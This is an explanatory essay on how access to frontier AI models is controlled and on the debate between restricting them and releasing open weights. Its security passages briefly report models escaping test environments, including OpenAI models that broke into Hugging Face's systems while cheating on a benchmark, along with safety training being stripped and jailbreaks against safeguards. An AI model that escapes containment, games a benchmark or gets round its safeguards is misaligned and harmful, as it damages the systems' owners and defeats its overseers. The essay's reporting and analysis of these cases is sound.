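# Controlled access to frontier AI and citizens' ability to build their own tools

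## How access to frontier AI is controlled and what building a tool requires

Frontier models are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. AI companies, and sometimes governments, decide who may use them, for what purposes, and which outputs those users receive. Controlling access in this way is called gatekeeping. A model's operator is the company that runs it on its own servers and sets the terms of use. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the operator keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so everyone else can use the model only on the operator's terms. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines. Gatekeeping matters a good deal to builders, meaning anyone who uses AI to make a tool, including people who cannot program and have no institution supporting them.

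The clearest case of controlled access in November 2026 was a model that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, sold under two names. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. They differ in their safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or outputs and block or divert those they judge risky. Fable runs with strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic loosens for Mythos customers, whom it vets first.

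Anyone in a supported country can buy access to Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it as available through paid subscription plans, the company's developer platform and three large cloud services. For most work, Fable performs almost as well as Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is much larger in security work, where Anthropic limits Fable deliberately. When Anthropic tested the first Fable model in June 2026 with flagged requests blocked, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.

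Access to Mythos requires joining a trusted access programme, which gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has one for life scientists and one for security workers, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access as individuals, although the November announcement mentions only organisations applying for Mythos. Anthropic aims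 to answer Defense applications within two days.

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, OpenAI used a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's, giving vetted defenders a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer guardrails.

### The path of one request

Suppose a volunteer in a small American town wants a program that reads the water utility's laboratory reports and explains in plain words what each contaminant does to people. The program will send every report to Fable 5.2 through the API, the interface builders' programs use to send requests to an operator's model.

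The volunteer must first open an account and set up billing, and may have to prove their identity. Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 and said they would apply in a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The trusted access programme for security always requires these checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Student cards, photocopies and digital driving licences are not accepted. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal.

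Access also depends on country. Anthropic does not offer its services in some places, including China, so the same volunteer would be blocked in Shanghai. Since September 2025, it has restricted access by ownership as well. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the firm operates. The terms of use also rule out some purposes. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing AI models. They would not prevent the volunteer from working with water reports.

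When the program sends its first report, the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* includes files, web search results and stored memory in this, so a line in the laboratory report can trigger a block even though the volunteer never typed it. On Fable models the classifiers look for offensive hacking techniques, certain kinds of work on building large language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. They also flag a large fraction of the biology queries that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning usable for good or harm, including queries about toxicology. They could conceivably flag a harmless question about what arsenic does to the kidneys as risky, which would be a false positive. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad" and does not currently recommend Fable models for professional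 biology research.

Fable answers the request unless a classifier flags it. If one does, the result depends on how the volunteer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model usually answers instead, which is called a fallback. Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology and language-model development, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. The app notifies the user of the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

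An API request has no fallback model until the builder sets one up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that until then, if a classifier blocks a request before any output, the API returns a successful response with a refusal label and no content. A program that checks only for error codes will show the townspeople a blank page. Once the volunteer has configured a fallback, the response names the model that answered, and later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to that model for about an hour. The fallback model has its own safety systems and may also refuse. Anthropic charges for a biology request refused before any output, but not for a hacking request refused at that point. It says it does this because billing makes mass attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive, and because it measures few false positives in the categories it bills.

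Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. When it introduced this rule in June, the rule applied to all traffic on models of this class, and Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data. By November, some customers who already had zero-retention agreements could keep them, and a planned system will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A volunteer with a water project will almost certainly have their data kept for the default 30 days.

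### User, purpose and output

Controls on frontier AI apply to the user, the purpose and the output. Identity checks, country rules and access tiers restrict who can use a model. Terms of use restrict what it can be used for, and applicants to the trusted access programmes must also describe their planned work. Classifiers and fallbacks control the output. These controls fail in different ways. A check on the user admits a malicious person who has the right documents and turns away a harmless person who lacks them, while a classifier that processes only text has little information about who wrote it or why.

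Purpose is the main concern in this debate, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Someone patching their own software and someone planning to break into a system would both write that, so the operator looks for evidence about the person. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm that lacks the standard industry credentials must show Anthropic a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent work sample or client reference. These requirements seem a reasonable proxy for good purpose, but they favor people with a paper trail, which a builder with no institution is least likely to have.

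### Levels of access

How much a builder can do also depends on how deep the access goes.

| Level | What a builder can do | What a builder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Ask questions, have the model write code or documents, keep the results | Make the model a working part of one's own program |
| API | Have a program send requests automatically and serve other people with the answers | See or change the weights, or go on using the model after the operator withdraws it |
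| Fine-tuning: further training of an operator's model on the builder's own examples | Change how the model behaves on a particular task | Take the changed model away from the operator's servers |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model, and keep a copy for good | Avoid the cost of hardware, or get more capability than the open models have |
| Training one's own model | Choose the data, the design and the rules | Reach the frontier without very large sums of money |

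Many tools can be built with only the access described in the top row of the table. If the volunteer asks a chat product to write a script that turns laboratory reports into charts, the script will keep working whatever later happens to Claude. The program that explains contaminants calls the model every time someone uses it, so it stops working if the model becomes unavailable. Gatekeeping can make both tools harder to build, but it can disable only the second once it is built.

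OpenAI is restricting access to fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed its self-serve platform to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A further step, dated 6 January 2027, applies to customers who are still active. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI deprecates their base models. A newcomer who wants to change a model's behaviour beyond giving it instructions now has more reason to look for open weights.

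### What building a tool requires

Seen from the builder's side, access is worth having only so far as it meets six conditions.

1. Enough capability. The model has to do the task well, which often takes much less than the frontier. Fallbacks complicate this, because a tool may get one model's answer for one report and a weaker model's for the next.

2. Permission for the purpose. The terms have to allow the work, and the classifiers have to let it through in practice. A builder can have the first without the second.

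3. A model that will not vanish. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already lists it as a legacy model, with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. That is one year of assurance for anyone who built on it at launch. Membership of the security programme is less certain still, as Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

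4. Freedom to modify. Some tools need a model that knows a local language or a specialised record format, or one without a behaviour that gets in the way. Instructions can do part of this, and the rest takes fine-tuning or the weights.

5. A bearable price. Say that each water report takes 20,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to explain. At Fable 5.2's prices that comes to 16 cents plus 8 cents, or 24 cents a report. A thousand reports a month cost $240, which is small change for a company and perhaps too much for a volunteer.

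6. A way to share the result. Under the security programme, Anthropic allows only internal use by default, and each service or product for customers needs its own approval. A firm can apply to have its staff use the model and hand over finished work. It can also apply to offer a defensive product whose customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. For products in which customers can prompt the model, there is as yet no application to fill in. An independent researcher with Mythos access may therefore use it to find flaws in their own software, but may not put a Mythos-based security assistant online for other people to question.

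No level of access meets all six requirements well. An API to a closed frontier model gives the builder high capability, but limited ability to modify the model or count on keeping access to it. Downloadable weights can be kept and modified, and their licences usually permit sharing, but the builder has to find the hardware and is limited to the capability of the best open models.

### Main dates in 2026

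- 5 February: OpenAI begins a pilot of identity-based trusted access for security work.
- April: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, under the name Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: Anthropic disables both models for all customers after a US export control directive on access by foreign nationals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.
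- 1 July: Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports the return of Fable 5 worldwide.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Three views and what divides them

People tend to take one of three views on these arrangements. Some would restrict the most capable models because, they argue, a model that can find software flaws or design proteins can do great damage if misused, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Others would keep models open, arguing that the ability to build should not depend on a company's consent and that wide access also helps people defend against misuse. A third group accepts restriction but wants it governed by public rules rather than the discretion of operators or officials, with published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right to appeal to someone independent.

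Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. One factual question is how much a frontier model adds to what an attacker could already do. Another is how many legitimate builders the classifiers and vetting stop, and whether better design could let them through. A third is whether operators and governments have used control over access for ends other than safety, which would weaken the case for trusting their discretion.

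The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is short, restricting closed models adds little safety and burdens builders little, because attackers and builders alike need only wait for an open model. A long lag makes the restrictions both more effective and more burdensome. It then matters a great deal whether publicly or communally owned AI can give builders capable models that no single operator can withdraw.

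## The case for restricting the most capable models

The case for restriction concerns a few abilities, mainly finding and exploiting software flaws and designing dangerous biological agents. Its supporters do not necessarily object to wide access to AI in general. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it a mistake to let worry about frontier systems justify locking down systems that pose little risk. The argument has four premises:

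1. Some models can help a small group do harm on a very large scale.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall or update them.
3. An operator that keeps the weights can watch how people use the model and correct what goes wrong.
4. A period of restricted access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool.

### Harm on a large scale

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the danger as "uplift", meaning help in causing serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The evidence for this is fairly concrete in security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built a working exploit that could have let an attacker forge certificates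 and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

The evidence on biology is weaker. Anthropic asked Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Without training for the task, the models beat specialised protein models, but Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this context. It restricted most biology requests largely out of caution, because it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough.

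### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports this view and adds that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which is a good reason to check Amodei's argument, but his factual claim about released weights is correct.

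Toh and Jain note that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Tests before release also give little information about the versions people later run, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

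Safeguards on open-weight models still look weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so an independent replication would be welcome.

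Safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Toh and Jain mention a team that stripped the protections from GPT-4 through its fine-tuning interface. In such a case, the operator can at least detect the attempt and end it.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, though it does not determine how long to wait.

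### Watching and correcting a hosted model

Hosting a model helps only if the operator's controls work. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all the safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps traffic for 30 days partly to catch attacks that are spread over many requests.

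Hosting a model also lets its developer give users different levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt for a user without vetting, 46 for a user with Defense Access, and none for a user with Red Team Access. The Red Team user could complete 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. A developer cannot set different access levels for people who have downloaded the weights.

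Monitoring has limits, though. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. An operator's reports include only the misuse it detected.

### From GPT-2 to tiers of access

AI companies restricted releases long before Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared it with selected partners. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to mature within a year or two and feared that it could then be used for disinformation or propaganda. The staged release was meant to give people time to assess each version before the next came out.

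In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules on use, monitor users and revoke access. Unlike staged release, which only delays wider access, structured access can continue indefinitely. In 2024, however, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet support restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew.

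The companies now justify their programmes mainly by the need to help defenders first. When OpenAI began its trusted access pilot in February 2026, it expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon. It wanted defenders to have its best models before then, and committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from the public because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It repeated on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had yet to develop them. A week later it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough for general release. The safeguards may well have been nearly finished by 2 June, but outsiders had little way to judge when the reason for withholding the model no longer applied.

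Toh and Jain want to take that judgement away from developers. They propose three tiers, which national AI safety institutes or a standards body would administer:

- Tier 1, for learning, covers models of deliberately limited capability. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
- Tier 2, for research and development, covers substantial capability below the frontier. Users register and accept controls that tighten as capability rises, and some models may still have open weights.
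- Tier 3, for models at or near the frontier, is open only to vetted organisations and purposes, with identity checks and logging. Nobody may publish the weights.

A regulator would give each system a tier from 1 to 3 on four measures: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field of use, and declared use together with demonstrated safety. The system's overall tier would be the highest of the four. A model with frontier-level autonomy would therefore go into Tier 3 even if it were made for schools.

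Toh and Jain also define X as the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anonymous download), and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B may never rise as C, A or D rises, and may never fall as demonstrated safety (S) improves. At a maximum level of capability, B reaches zero and nobody should build the system. Toh and Jain state the principle exactly but assign no values to B, so a regulator cannot use the formula to decide where any particular model belongs.

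### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations it chose under Project Glasswing. Within weeks these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. By October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, based on survey data from only some of the partners.

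Mozilla's result is good evidence because it covers repairs as well as discoveries. Outsiders can check very little of the other evidence. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger covers only the open-source software that Anthropic has scanned itself, much of it maintained by volunteers.

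The open-source results look much worse. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November, and its main finding was that Anthropic had marked only 217 flaws as fixed after seven months (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The table combines figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an earlier review titled *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and Cornelißen's check of Anthropic's dashboard.

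| Flaws in open-source software | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched by maintainers, on Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%. That comparison is too harsh, since most candidates had never reached a maintainer. Cornelißen notes that the dashboard shows that maintainers have published fixes for 629 flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by then, so maintainers had patched about 12% of them. By the same measure, they patched 208 between September and November, whereas VulnCheck counts 15. Even so, the number of reported flaws that Anthropic had not marked as fixed more than doubled.

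The bottleneck is the people who assess and fix the flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and in May Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Poor reports add to their work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine still awaited assessment. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so it would be sensible to discount any count of serious flaws that relies on Claude's rating alone.

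Organisations that repair their own code have moved much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes one case. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This complicates the case for restriction because it suggests that having the staff and authority to change the code matters at least as much as exclusive access to the strongest model.

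VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's review, takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But the rate could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time. The figure leaves out the partners' private findings and the thousands of flaws still awaiting a fix, so I would not put much weight on it either way.

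The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights by early September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

In November Anthropic decided to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another model. Some serious reports had already passed the old deadline, and Anthropic gave those maintainers 30 more days. If the flaws are still not fixed by then, attackers will be able to read about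 them.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that some of the organisations with access may have poor security. VKTR ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous model days after launch. Operators also have accidents, and Anthropic's *Security* lists an investigation into three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems.

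Anthropic gives new Glasswing partners access only after they meet security requirements. Partners use the model without holding its weights, so Anthropic can also cut off a compromised account. Cutting off the account is a reasonable response to a stolen password, but it does not help if a thief copies a partner's list of unpatched flaws.

Restriction also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic has said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools, but in June it was expanding Glasswing to only about 200 partners. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had to use open models to analyse the logs of an attack on it because closed models refused.

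Supporters of restriction can reply that people benefit from repairs without using the model themselves. When wolfSSL's maintainers fixed their library, everyone who installed the update was safer. This helps with widely shared software but does little for code that a small organisation has written for itself. If a volunteer wrote a town's water-report program, the town gets the patched library, but nobody in Glasswing will look at the program. The volunteer could still check it with a publicly available model, which would probably find many of the ordinary mistakes.

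The most damaging objection to any single company's policy is that similar models appear elsewhere without limits. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's experience suggests that it does, although the comparison is with one older Claude model and does not show how much effort went into each search. Anthropic concedes that many models on general sale already find large numbers of flaws. It claims that Mythos Preview was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them, and the ability to exploit flaws matters most to an attacker.

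GLM-5.3 removed much of whatever lead there was. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish regardless, and say their framework would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but would not end it. Zhipu itself held the weights back for a time. In ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says that this is, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab has publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Delaying release therefore has some appeal even among developers of open models.

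By 6 October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the gravest warnings, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

### Delay, tiers and general limits

These premises support a delay fairly well if the restricted model is clearly ahead of those attackers can get and defenders use the time. Both conditions partly held in 2026. A delay justified on these grounds should end once attackers can download a comparable model.

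The argument also supports a separate tier for a few abilities, if classifiers can tell those abilities apart from the rest. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback to a weaker model, which suggests that most users lost nothing. That overall figure doesn't reflect the experience of people who work in biology, because Fable 5 at launch passed most biology requests to a weaker model.

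Developers can patch a program in weeks, but there is no comparably quick way to protect people against a new virus. A head start therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in security, and a restriction on biology has no natural end date. The case for such a restriction depends almost entirely on how much the models would help an attacker, which is where the public evidence is thinnest.

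A general limit on what people may build with frontier models needs several premises that do not follow from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. Supporters would have to show that nobody can separate the dangerous abilities from general competence, so that only restricting the whole model works. They would also have to show that vetting stops enough dangerous people to justify turning away harmless ones, that comparable models are not freely available elsewhere, and that the harm prevented outweighs the loss of tools that people would otherwise have built.

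Toh and Jain's highest tier comes close to such a limit. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, so it would belong in Tier 3 even when used for a harmless purpose. The volunteer with the water reports could no longer simply buy access, and would have to go through vetting or use a Tier 2 model. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 to keep that drawback manageable.

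## The case for open models and unrestricted building

Toh and Jain treat the concentration of capability as a manageable drawback, but advocates of open models see it as one of the main dangers. These advocates make four arguments, which have different weak points. They argue that nobody should need permission to make things, that outsiders find uses no developer planned, that everyone is safer when many people can look for flaws and work on defenses, and that no small group should control a technology this powerful.

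Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made versions of all four arguments in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for frontier models. The debate revived in June 2026, when Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 for building language models and a US export order then took the model offline.

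Most of these advocates want some rules. Andrew Ng, who used to work at Google Brain, criticises Anthropic and the government in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), but says Fable's limits on hacking and bioweapons "seem well justified". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, rejects "openness at all costs" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026).

### Liberty

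Howard argues that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a device will never cause harm, so the only way to rule out misuse is to keep people away from the model and give them a narrow service instead. When someone does harm with other general tools, the law usually punishes that person and not the toolmaker. Howard wants the same approach for AI, with rules on risky uses such as medicine but none on training or publishing models.

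Ben Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a company known for an open image model. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he argues that powerful open models should be legal by default. He says a government should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence.

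The argument is strongest for people threatened by their own government. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, points out in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that governments can ask an AI operator for a dissident's queries, whereas a model running on the dissident's own laptop sends nothing to anyone. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

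Liberty is a strong argument against a law that forbids people to publish or download weights. Such a law might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. The liberty argument is much weaker against a company that keeps its own weights private, because the freedom to build does not entitle anyone to someone else's model. Ng asks readers to imagine Microsoft barring customers from using its tools to write competing software. That would be outrageous mainly because so many people depend on Microsoft, so the example is about power more than liberty.

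### Innovation

Open weights let people adapt a model in ways its developer never considered. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a builder can retrain an open model on confidential records without sending them to anyone, which matters in healthcare and finance. Open models also help researchers, because operators regularly retire closed models and others then cannot repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters on closed models can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online when some are abusive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

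By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that people use the freedom to modify models, but don't measure the quality of the results.

Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu rely more on the history of software. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), they mention Linux, which now runs most cloud computing, and the first version of Facebook, which its founders built entirely on open-source programs. The precedent only partly applies to open models. Programmers can read open-source code and send improvements back to a shared project, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of open models usually don't see how people use their models, so they learn less from users than operators of closed models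 do. Much research also needs the training data, which few open-model developers publish.

### Many eyes and many defenders

Lambert and Xu quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for censorship or hidden behaviour and try to train it out. A town could have someone test a model before relying on it, instead of taking the developer's word.

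However, fixing a weak safeguard in an open model differs from patching a flaw in Linux. Linux users install the patch because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who wants to misuse the model keeps the old copy.

The best evidence about defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia made this the main example in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* (2026), which announced a group of companies that will build and share open security tools. In this one case, keeping the weights closed did not contain the attacker, and the safeguards on closed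 models hindered the victim's response. A trusted access programme might have helped, but probably only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic on 27 July, disputed the general claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". The Glasswing results give some support to both sides. Wider access would probably help organisations that can repair their own code, but it might overwhelm volunteer maintainers with still more reports.

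### Dispersal of power

Howard argues that if AI becomes enormously powerful, people with full access to a model will be able to do far more than people with a restricted service, including building the next model faster. He expects anyone rich or ruthless enough to get full access anyway. In 2023 he put the price of training a model at about $100 million, which most governments and many large companies could pay, and the weights are numbers that a thief can copy. Restriction would therefore deny full access to ordinary people but not to governments, large firms or criminals. A board that licensed developers might also become the most powerful body in the world, and companies would have strong reason to capture it.

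Later writers worry about a less dramatic kind of dependence. Brooks calls it "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few firms. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it was entitled to decide who may do AI research with its models, and says good intentions "are not a governance system". Kapoor and colleagues argue more modestly that only a closed model's developer decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who builds on it, and that products built on the same model can all fail at once. An essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that governments should treat decentralising AI as a goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust.

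This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because it holds even if the people running the leading companies are honest and careful. But open weights are only a partial remedy. Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions, so people who have a copy of today's model still cannot train its successor. Brooks concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will give such models away, and maybe only for a time. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power. Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money. It would give academics frontier-scale computing, but its budget would still be smaller than those of the largest companies.

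### The July letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The letter argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and protect customers from being locked in to one provider. It admits that developers cannot control weights once they release them. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

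Many of them stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open models could become its main customers if OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. According to Gladstein, Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face. Replit sells a service for building software with other companies' models, so it would benefit from cheaper ones. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

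Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter only after people had noticed their absence. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning Washington about powerful open models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly fears officials deciding which models it may release. Neither OpenAI nor Google was in the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*.

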